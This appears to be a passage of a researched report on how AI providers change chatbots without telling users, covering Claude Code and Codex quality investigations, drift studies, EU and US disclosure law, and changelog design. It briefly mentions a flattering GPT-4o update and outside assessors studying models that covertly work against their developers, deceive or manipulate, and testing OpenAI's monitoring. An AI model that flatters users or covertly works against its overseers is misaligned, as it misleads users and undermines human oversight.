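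Cherny later examined five sessions from another user. Every request had used high effort, so the new default was not the cause. Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, in turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, and another got similarly poor results. The postmortem does not mention this problem, so the three causes it lists may not account for every complaint.

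Splitting the reports matters most when two changes start at the same time. On March 26, the day the reasoning bug appeared, Anthropic also made Free, Pro and Max users reach their usage limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Users could not tell from the date alone which change had used up their allowance. A Team customer with the problem could rule out the new limits, which didn't apply to that plan. A Pro user could compare mornings with evenings, and new sessions with resumed ones.

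The changelog is only partly useful for the last step. Anthropic recorded the lower effort on March 4, but only for Opus 4.6 on the Max and Team plans. The April 10 entry lists dozens of fixes but not the one for lost reasoning. It does list a fix for large sessions that lost their context when resumed, a different bug that a reader could easily mistake for the cause. The April 16 entry doesn't mention the length limits.

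### Why Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problem

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation. Many employees used internal builds of Claude Code, made for testing new features, instead of the version customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One experiment involved message queuing on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

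The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only after an hour's pause, which few tests include. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its evaluations were too narrow to catch the effect of the length limits before release.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's system prompt. It also plans a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality.

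When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, it had already moved its staff to the public version. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, linked users' feedback to the hardware that had handled each request, and compared versions of the program, types of hardware and prompts. They ruled out recent prompt changes and web search as causes, but found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI retired, and a sampling bug that made replies switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI found no single large fault, which can happen even when many of the complaints are justified.

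### The limits of a notice

Anthropic did explain the lower effort to users, in a Claude Code dialog that let them opt out. After complaints, it added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium setting.

This doesn't show that they preferred it. One user replied to Cherny that they had not known about the new default until output quality collapsed, and that they lost about a day of work as a result. People often dismiss a dialog before they have seen any effect, then don't think of it when something goes wrong a week later. The changelog also called medium effort a "sweet spot", which gave readers little reason to expect worse work.

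A known change can also draw attention away from an unknown one. When Axios asked about the complaints in mid-April for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a March 6 post about the effort setting. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug six days before the article appeared.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

The same Axios article mentions another theory, that users had simply grown used to something that once felt magical. People do become harder to please, but Anthropic's postmortem showed a week later that this was at best a partial explanation.

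The best evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which covers 1.26 million votes cast on the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The votes studied were on pairs of models with fixed versions.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
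|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Same pair, easy prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Same pair, each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |

These increases are large, given that voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average. Harder questions can't easily explain them, because they also appeared on easy prompts. Voters also didn't lose the ability to tell good answers from bad, since throughout 2024, when they chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often as before.

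The study is limited because its voters chose to spend time comparing models, its records identify them only by network address, and a fixed model can still run with different settings. But the rise also appeared among models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which makes a hidden change in settings less likely. A rise of 1.71 points a month is too slow to explain a wave of complaints that begins within a few days.

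An assistant can also seem to get worse because its user's tasks have become harder. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If hard tasks go from one-fifth of the user's work to one-half, the overall success rate falls from 88% to 77.5% with no change in the assistant. OpenAI found a similar shift in usage in its Codex investigation, where people had connected more tools over time and more sessions had reached compaction.

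Chance also accounts for some complaints, since even an unchanged assistant gives some users a run of bad replies. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. On April 12, 2026, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had dropped 15 points on its benchmark, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. But the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%, according to a researcher quoted by VentureBeat.

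There may be a real fault even when the evidence of a change is weak. In January 2026, a daily benchmark of Claude Code seemed to show a drop in performance, but it ran only 50 tasks a day, too few to be sure. Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed in an online discussion of the result that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it two days later.

### What saved prompts can settle

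Saved prompts are much more useful if the original replies are saved too. A user can pair each old reply with a new reply to the same prompt, shuffle each pair, hide the dates and choose the better reply. If the user prefers the old reply in 28 of 40 pairs, the replies have probably become worse by that user's standards, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the user shows no clear preference but now finds many of the old replies disappointing too, the user's standards have probably risen.

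Providers that collect ratings can make a similar correction using models that never change. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models individually, and 17 seemed to be getting worse. After they subtracted the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A result of "no difference" should include a margin of error that shows how large a change the test could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for its own measurements. The prompts must also reproduce the conditions of the complaint. One saved task with a break of more than an hour in the middle might have revealed Claude Code's reasoning bug, but a thousand single questions in new chats would not have.

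## Laws and promises that call for notice of a change

Users would have less need to detect changes themselves if providers had to announce them. As of December 2026, a few laws require providers to document or report some changes, but the information goes mostly to regulators and business customers. A 2019 EU consumer law comes closest to giving ordinary users a right to know about changes.

### The EU AI Act

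Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which include the models behind the main chatbots, to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Providers must show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Companies that build products on the model also get a version, but the public doesn't.

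Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), nothing a provider does to its model after the large initial training run creates a new model. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 would therefore have counted as the same model as its predecessor. OpenAI would have had to update its documentation, but not to tell ChatGPT's users.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. A host that quantizes an open-weight model does little or no training, so it would almost certainly stay below the threshold too, even if its customers got noticeably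 worse answers.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU has since amended the Act through a regulation published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) opens with a list of the main changes, which includes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, but no duty to tell users about updates.

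### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), they update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a company that builds on the model asks for information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, the provider normally has 14 days to answer, which helps a developer who already suspects a change. The Code encourages providers to publish this information but does not require them to.

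The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is stricter, but it applies only to models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. Providers of these models write a Model Report on each model's risks and how they control those risks. Grounds for updating the report include a material change in how products use the model, or in the model itself through further post-training, additional tools or more computing power per answer.

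A provider that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It sends the report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the provider sends an interim version. A provider also updates the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

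Each updated report includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. The AI Office may therefore get a better changelog than the provider's customers do. Providers publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

A change of tone will usually fall outside all this. But if a provider learns that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health, it has 15 days to send the AI Office a first report, and a later report must analyze the cause. These reports could reveal an unannounced update, but only after someone had been hurt.

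### California and New York

California has the strongest rule on public notice. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one it already offers. A *frontier model* is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as help with making biological weapons.

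The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer decides how to apply the term and explains its method in a safety framework that it must publish and follow. Two developers could therefore treat the same update differently. Because the law is about catastrophes, a developer could reasonably decide that a friendlier tone or a shorter memory is not a substantial modification.

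Anthropic published its framework shortly before the law took effect and called for a federal law requiring companies to update system cards when they substantially modify a model. Such a rule would lead to reports like OpenAI's safety document on the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, which changed the model but kept its name.

According to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, an older California law requires developers to post documentation on their training data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. Editing a system prompt involves no new training data, so this documentation would reveal little about the edit.

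New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California's law, the amended act uses the phrase "substantially modified" and leaves developers to define it in their frameworks (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives users no right to sue over violations.

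The US government also sets terms for the language models its agencies buy. Under an executive order of July 2025, sellers can meet a transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt or test results. They disclose it to the agency, so it doesn't help ordinary subscribers.

### Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts for digital services in general, and its Article 19 deals with changes to a service that a consumer uses over a period of time. It doesn't mention AI. A company may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, but only if:

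- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the change costs the consumer nothing extra
- the company informs the consumer "in a clear and comprehensible manner".

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then leave free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, but the company must still tell the consumer about that option.

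A provider generally can't use its terms of service to avoid these rules, even with a clause that lets it change a consumer service at any time without notice.

### A lowered default

Suppose a provider lowers the default reasoning effort for everyone on a $20 plan and tells nobody. The model's weights are the same, so the provider is unlikely to owe a public report in California or, from January, in New York. The Code of Practice lists an increase in computing power per answer as a reason to update a Model Report, presumably because it can make a model more dangerous, but it doesn't list a decrease. Even if the provider did send a report to the AI Office, subscribers would not see it.

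Only Article 19 could require the provider to tell the subscriber, and only if the subscriber is a consumer covered by EU law. The provider might argue that the default is an ordinary setting, so adjusting it does not modify the service. This argument is not very convincing, because how carefully the model works is a large part of what the subscriber pays for. A court could still accept it, especially if the contract describes the service loosely.

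The provider could more plausibly argue that the harm is minor. In OpenAI's launch results for GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort lowered the score on a test of long professional tasks by only 1.7 points. If a court agreed, the subscriber would lose the rights to advance notice and to leave, but the provider would still have to inform them of the change.

The company could also point out that the old setting is still in the menu. Keeping that setting available would remove the right to leave, but it makes notice more important, because people who don't know the default has changed have no reason to change it back.

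OpenAI would have had trouble with this last argument in January 2026, when it also lowered ChatGPT's Extended setting by accident and explained this only weeks later, in release notes that subscribers had to look up. Anthropic came closer to what Article 19 describes when it lowered Claude Code's default in March, because it explained the change in a dialog and let users opt out. But a programmer who buys Claude Code for work is probably not a consumer under the directive.

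### Duties for each kind of change

The table applies these rules to the changes described so far. Its entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts or regulators might disagree. The Code column assumes that the provider follows the Code and that the model has systemic risk.

| Change | Report to the AI Office under the Code | Public report in California | Notice to EU consumers under Article 19 |
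|---|---|---|---|
| When it is due | Finished before release; sent within five business days of approval | By the time of release | In advance if the harm is more than minor; otherwise no set deadline |
| New weights | Yes, if abilities or tendencies change materially | If the developer considers the change substantial | Probably |
| Lower reasoning effort | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably |
| Sampling or quantization | Only if the effect is material | Unlikely | Possibly |
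| Accidental bug | Mainly if it leads to a serious incident | Unlikely | Probably not; the directive's rules on faulty services fit better |
| Safety classifier or router | Possibly, if protection becomes weaker | Unclear | Probably, if users lose answers they used to get |
| New tool | Yes, if it materially extends what the model can do | Unlikely | Possibly |
| System prompt, tool wording or injected instructions | Only if the effect is material | Unlikely | Possibly |
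| Rules for memory or compaction | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, if the assistant forgets more |
| A/B test | Depends on what the provider tests | Depends on what the provider tests | As for the change itself; Article 19 has no exception for experiments |

The entries marked "probably" all come from a consumer law that was not written with chatbots in mind. Outside the EU, users mostly have to rely on providers' promises.

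### OpenAI's promise of May 2025

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle model updates, but further down in the same post it wrote only that it would "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. The weaker promise requires OpenAI to judge in advance which changes are meaningful, and it had just misjudged the April update to GPT-4o.

Both versions cover less than users might assume, because a promise about "models", if read strictly, doesn't include memory, tools or A/B tests. The table compares the promise with the Model Release Notes.

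| Change | What OpenAI recorded in the notes |
|---|---|
| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | The withdrawal, but not the release |
| Safety routing, September 2025 | Nothing until October 3, when OpenAI revised it |
| Shorter thinking time, January 2026 | The cuts, 25 days late and without their size |
| New personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | The intended effect, but not the wording |
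| New style for GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | The intended effect |
| New weights behind the alias chat-latest, June 2026 | Nothing; OpenAI recorded them only in its API changelog |

OpenAI has not kept the stronger version of its promise, so readers can't treat a gap in the notes as evidence that nothing changed. It does announce many changes, including some to system prompts, which the promise did not strictly cover.

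OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations, and its June 2025 notes on o3-pro have a section on them. That section lists missing features, such as image generation, but no weaknesses in the model's answers.

OpenAI gives much better notice when it removes a model. In May 2026 it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. Users would notice a missing model immediately, so OpenAI would gain little by staying silent. They are much less likely to notice a change in how long a model thinks, so announcing that change is more useful.

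California's law wouldn't help someone enforce the promise, because its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

### Anthropic's promises after April 2026

In its postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic mostly promised to make changes more carefully. Besides the broader tests and gradual rollouts already mentioned, it had built tools that help staff review and audit edits to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would also get "soak periods", in which staff watch for problems before rolling the change out further.

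These measures should prevent some bad changes, but they don't give users notice of the rest. A gradual rollout can even make a change harder to recognize from outside, because it reaches users on different days and some don't have it yet when others start to complain.

Anthropic said it would explain product decisions in depth on a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and post the same updates on GitHub. It did not promise to announce every change, or to announce changes in advance. Developers may well follow both sites, but someone who uses Claude Cowork for office work probably doesn't, even though the same faults had affected that product.

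Anthropic promised less than OpenAI, so its promise is easier to keep. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can't see the tests or the soak periods. OpenAI's promise was specific enough for users to discover that the company had broken it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based project, scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, had separate questions on whether a developer explained how it numbers versions and whether it kept a public changelog. Another question in the index is which of seven methods a developer uses to obtain training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites Anthropic's own documents for the answer.

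This approach works well for facts that a company either publishes or doesn't. It works less well for changelogs, because a company can publish an incomplete one that looks much like a complete one. To find an omission such as OpenAI's missing o4-mini entry, the index would have to compare each company's changelog with independent evidence of what had changed.

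## Deciding which changes to disclose, and in what form

The law leaves most decisions about public notice to the provider. Even a provider that wants to be open has to choose what to publish, because few people would read a list of every edit, and some details would help people get around safeguards.

### Six questions about a change

- Is there a discrete event to log? A new default takes effect at a particular time. A chat that grows too long can change the replies just as much, but the provider did nothing that day.
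- Can the provider describe the effect? It can measure thinking time in seconds, but a new tone is harder to summarize.
- Would the details help people evade a safeguard? A list of the phrases that trigger a classifier would. The date of an update usually wouldn't.
- Would they expose a user's data? Stored memories are private, but the rules for writing them are the same for everyone.
- Would they spoil a test? That depends mostly on whether people learn which version they have.
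- Would there be too many entries to read?

Concerns about evasion, privacy or testing usually apply to one detail, such as a threshold or a group assignment, and the provider can publish the rest. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. This helps programmers understand why their requests were flagged without giving attackers much help.

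The table applies the questions to ten kinds of change. The answers are judgments, and a provider that knows its own systems might reasonably answer some of the questions differently.

| Change | Discrete event? | Can the provider describe the effect? | Main difficulty | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight refresh | Yes | Partly, through selected tests | Unmeasured side effects | Immediate entry with test results |
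| Effort default | Yes | Yes, in seconds and accuracy | None | Immediate entry |
| Serving software or hardware | Yes | Often there is none to describe | Volume | Entry if tests detect a shift; label on replies |
| Classifier threshold | Yes | Yes, as rates | Evasion | Date and direction; rates by subject |
| Routing | Yes, for the rules and for each switch | Yes, as the share of messages switched | Evasion, if the triggers are exact | Entry for the rules; label on replies |
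| Tool definitions | Yes | Partly | Volume | Published text with an automatic history |
| Injected instructions | Yes, for the wording and each insertion | Partly | Evasion | Notice in the chat; text now or later |
| Memory rules | Yes | Partly | Privacy, if examples come from real users | Entry for the rules; private view of the notes |
| Truncation and compaction | Yes, for the rules | Yes, as the amount of chat kept | The effect depends on each chat | Entry for the rules; marker in the chat |
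| Experiments | Yes, a start and an end | Only afterwards | Spoiling the test | Delayed entry |

A long list of edits is manageable if readers can search it by product, component and week. Suppose a provider makes 20 edits a week, or 1,040 a year. Someone tracing a complaint needs only the edits that could have caused it. If the edits are spread evenly over five products and four components, a search for one product and one component in the right week returns about one entry.

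A provider can't announce a bug it doesn't know about, but it can log the deployment that introduced the bug and add the bug's effect to that entry later.

### Immediate public entries

OpenAI's API changelog contains both good and poor examples of how to disclose changes, as its wording in February and autumn 2026 shows.

| Date | Change | Stated effect | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
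| February 3 | Faster serving software for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex | About 40% faster; same weights | None |
| September 25 | Fix for a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and Luna process images | Better results on visual tasks | Rerun evaluations and retry affected work |
| October 30 | Compaction in the Agents API runs in the background by default | May use more tokens | A setting that restores the old behavior |
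| November 24 | New model behind chat-latest | None | Use GPT-6.2 for finished products |

The October entry is the best model for disclosing a changed default, because a developer can read it in a few seconds, learn the change's possible drawbacks and undo it. The February entry is useful because it rules out reduced work as the reason for faster answers. By coincidence, OpenAI cut ChatGPT's Standard thinking time again on the same day. A person who noticed faster answers in both products could have assumed a single cause, although only ChatGPT was doing less work.

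Redirects are among the easiest changes to log, since an entry needs little more than a date, the old name and the new one. Together AI's changelog entry for its Mistral redirect was enough for outside researchers to confirm their test result.

A short changelog entry takes little staff time to write. Measuring the change's effect takes more, and the provider may not want to publish the result, for example if answers became faster but slightly less accurate. Users can also blame a disclosed change for unrelated problems, so the entry should name the products and models that the change does not affect.

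### Delayed entries

A provider can wait to publish the details until an experiment ends or until it has closed a gap in a safeguard. For an experiment, the entry could give the dates, the share of users, each version, the measure used to compare them and the decision. The tester's account of the shorter plans in Claude Code included most of these details.

The provider could also notify the affected accounts afterwards: "From March 2 to March 15, your account had shorter plans." A company that had been measuring how much Claude Code helped its programmers could then exclude those two weeks from its results.

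When a provider delays disclosing a change, someone who loses a day to a strange fault in March gets no help from an explanation published in May. The provider may also find reasons to keep postponing an awkward changelog entry, so it should set the publication date before the test begins.

### Rates before and after

When a provider updates a classifier, it can publish the share of requests refused on each subject before and after the update without revealing the threshold. It should run both versions on the same prompts, because refusal rates in ordinary traffic can change when users ask different questions.

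Readers also need the share of harmful prompts that each version catches, to tell a more accurate classifier from a more lenient one. That figure is more sensitive, because a detailed breakdown would show attackers where the classifier is weakest. A provider could publish the figure for broad categories and give the details to outside assessors.

Measuring refusal rates by subject also requires a provider to test many prompts. If a chatbot refuses 0.5% of 10,000 harmless prompts spread evenly over 16 subjects, that is 50 refusals in total but only about three per subject. Two extra refusals on one subject would raise its rate by about two-thirds and could easily be due to chance.

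Developers can already track some moderation rates themselves. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let them request moderation scores for a message and its reply together, and has offered a dashboard of blocked requests. A developer who checks the dashboard every week can notice a sudden rise in blocks but can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier or the developer's customers caused it.

### Labels, and the end of system_fingerprint

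A label on each reply could identify the model and configuration that produced it. OpenAI's API returned a simple version with the reply, a short code called *system_fingerprint*. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the code identified the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options on OpenAI's servers.

Developers used the fingerprint with a *seed*, a number that makes the random choice of tokens repeatable. If two requests with the same seed and settings got different replies, the developer could compare their fingerprints. Different fingerprints suggested that OpenAI had changed something, while matching ones suggested that the small numerical variations described earlier were responsible.

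In practice, the codes were hard to interpret. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer trying to log model changes reported that four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo had returned one code three times and another code once. OpenAI was probably running several configurations at once. If one of them handled 5% of requests, a developer would have a 36% chance of missing it in 20 requests, and might mistake its first appearance for an update.

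A public list of fingerprint codes, with the date each one entered service and a brief note on what changed, would have solved most of this. Instead, OpenAI is dropping the fingerprint field. Its API reference page *Create chat completion*, as of November 2026, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as "Deprecated". The page lists replacements for several other deprecated fields, but not for these two.

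According to the same reference, developers can request a faster or cheaper service tier, and the response includes the tier OpenAI actually used, even if it differs from the one requested. OpenAI could label replies with their reasoning effort in the same way.

Labels matter more now because some outside tests no longer work on the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log probabilities or custom temperatures. This rules out log-probability tracking and the border-input test, which requires a very low temperature.

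A more useful label would have separate parts, as in this invented example:

```
model:          example-3
weights:        w14
serving:        s52
effort:         standard, version 3
system prompt:  p207
tools:          t58
```

If the labels on a good reply and a bad one differ only in the code for the tools, the user can ignore the other five lines at first. A program can generate the codes automatically, and they reveal nothing about the contents. The label should also record a switch to another model when it happens, so nobody has to ask the chatbot later which model replied.

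A label that people might share should probably leave out which experiments a user is in. With 27 independent tests, each covering half of all users, there are about 134 million possible combinations of test groups, so in a service with 100 million users, a full list of someone's groups would often identify a single account.

### Letting users see their own context

Some changes affect only one conversation, so a public changelog entry can't explain them. The provider could instead let users see everything the model received for a given reply, including memory, tool definitions, summaries and injected instructions. Claude Code has a setting that records full requests, which gives programmers much of this information.

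Such a view would have been very useful to the person whose chatbot stopped asking before it changed a shopping list. They could have read the summary, seen that it omitted the instruction to ask first, and typed the instruction again, without needing to plant locker numbers in test chats.

Providers have reason to hesitate before publishing the full text, which may contain commercial secrets or instructions that help people get around a safeguard. They could replace sensitive passages with a short notice, such as "safety reminder, version 7, about 500 words". The user would still know that the text was there, when it arrived and whether its version had changed.

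The view also has to stay private, because a shared screenshot of it could reveal a medical condition the user mentioned to the chatbot months earlier.

### A sealed record

A provider can withhold the details of a change at first and still prove later that it recorded them at the time. When it makes the change, it publishes a *hash* of the record, which is the output of a function such as SHA-256. Calculating the hash of a text is easy, but finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible.

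1. The provider writes the record, for example "Cybersecurity threshold changed from 0.90 to 0.70 on November 3."
2. It adds a long random number and calculates the hash of the whole text.
3. It publishes the hash with a date and keeps the text secret.
4. Six months later, it publishes the text and the random number. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the thresholds. Without it, an attacker who knew the format of the record could try all 10,201 pairs from 0.00 to 1.00 on a laptop and find the right one almost instantly.

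Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, but a hash alone doesn't help a user who needs an explanation today. The provider could also refuse to open an embarrassing record. If it numbers the hashes and promises to open all of them by fixed dates, outsiders will at least notice a missing one. It can publish a hash every day, even when nothing has changed, to avoid revealing when each change happened.

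A matching hash proves that the record is old but doesn't prove that it is true, since the provider could have written 0.70 and used 0.80. For weights, the provider can offer a stronger proof by showing mathematically that a reply came from a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for ordinary service, since one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

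### Outside assessors

Outside experts can check information that a company won't publish. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators access to it and has them publish their conclusions.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

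METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

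OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, whom it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
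- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire is to examine the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

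Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The criticism is fair, because employees' access isn't limited to selected models and records, though assessors on a limited assignment can still answer a narrow question well.

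OpenAI's four assignments do not include checking whether its changelogs are complete. Transluce's assignment comes closest, because better tests for manipulation could help OpenAI notice and describe an update's side effects.

An assessor could check fairly easily whether a changelog is complete. Suppose a provider made 400 changes in a year that its own tests showed had affected replies. The assessor could pick 50 of them at random from the internal deployment log and look for each one in the public record. If 10 were missing, the share missing among all 400 would probably be between 9% and 31%. The provider could publish that result without revealing any of the changes. Publishing it would also fill the gap in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

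Because the provider supplies the internal log, an assessor would need enough access to confirm that staff can't change the live product without creating an entry.

Assessors are also expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Most of that money is for questions much harder than whether a changelog is complete. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

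### How much should a provider log?

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects a model's output, including changes to serving software and even to the set of GPUs. Such changes can prevent researchers from reproducing their results. OpenAI's practice is looser. Ted Sanders conceded in February 2026 that the company does not log every small change to ChatGPT and Codex, but he did not defend the practice.

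Taken literally, the researchers' rule would require too much disclosure. In the laboratory, their method can detect a single step of training, and a provider with thousands of servers replaces hardware all the time. Most changelog entries would describe differences that no user could notice.

But a threshold makes the rule practical. If providers had to disclose only the large shifts that the researchers' monitoring flagged, Chutes, the host with the most endpoints in the study, would have published about 60 entries a year. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest that providers run the test on their own systems. A provider could publish its threshold and log every change above it for a few cents per endpoint.

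The size of a shift in probabilities doesn't always match its effect on users, so a provider would also need tests of refusals, flattery, length and accuracy, and a rule requiring a changelog entry for a clear change in any of them.

"Small" should therefore refer to the effect on replies, not the size of the edit. Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code took up one line of the system prompt, but the score on one evaluation fell by 3%. OpenAI has little basis to object that such entries are too trivial for a changelog, since its API changelog has an entry from June for a redesigned navigation menu and one from September 1, 2026 for letting developers connect through IPv6, a newer internet addressing system.

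OpenAI raised a more serious objection in August 2024, when it said that describing how a new GPT-4o had changed was a research problem. According to Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024), users guessed at the changes, and OpenAI denied one guess, that the model used a new method of multistep reasoning. After OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cited a similar earlier explanation, in which OpenAI called its model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort".

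The objection is partly right. Nobody can list everything that new weights will do differently, because a model can receive an unlimited variety of messages. But OpenAI's 2024 note shows that a company can announce a change without being able to describe it, and the entries for chat-latest announce changes this way in a few lines.

Disclosing the date of a change is useful even without any other details. Someone who tests a chatbot every week, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will get 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Someone who tests only after logged changes, if there are four a year, will get about one every five years. They will miss any changes the provider didn't log, so an occasional extra test is still sensible.

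Even if OpenAI can't describe an update completely, it should describe what it can. By March 2026, it could list phrases that GPT-5.3 Instant would use less often. It can also measure reply length, refusals and sycophancy before and after an update, and report the results with a warning that other things may have changed. The 2024 objection never applied to thinking time, because OpenAI can measure that directly.

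### A record for January 10, 2026

A *model change record* is a changelog entry with a fixed set of fields, so that people and programs can search it. The example below describes the deliberate cut to ChatGPT's thinking time. The date, the levels and the reason come from OpenAI's later account. The record number, the rollout and the measurements are invented.

Record 2026-01-10-01 covers a change to GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. The change reduced thinking time at the Light and Standard levels and left Extended and Heavy unchanged. It applies to everyone who uses Light or Standard, including people who have never chosen a level, because Standard is the default. The rollout was complete on January 10.

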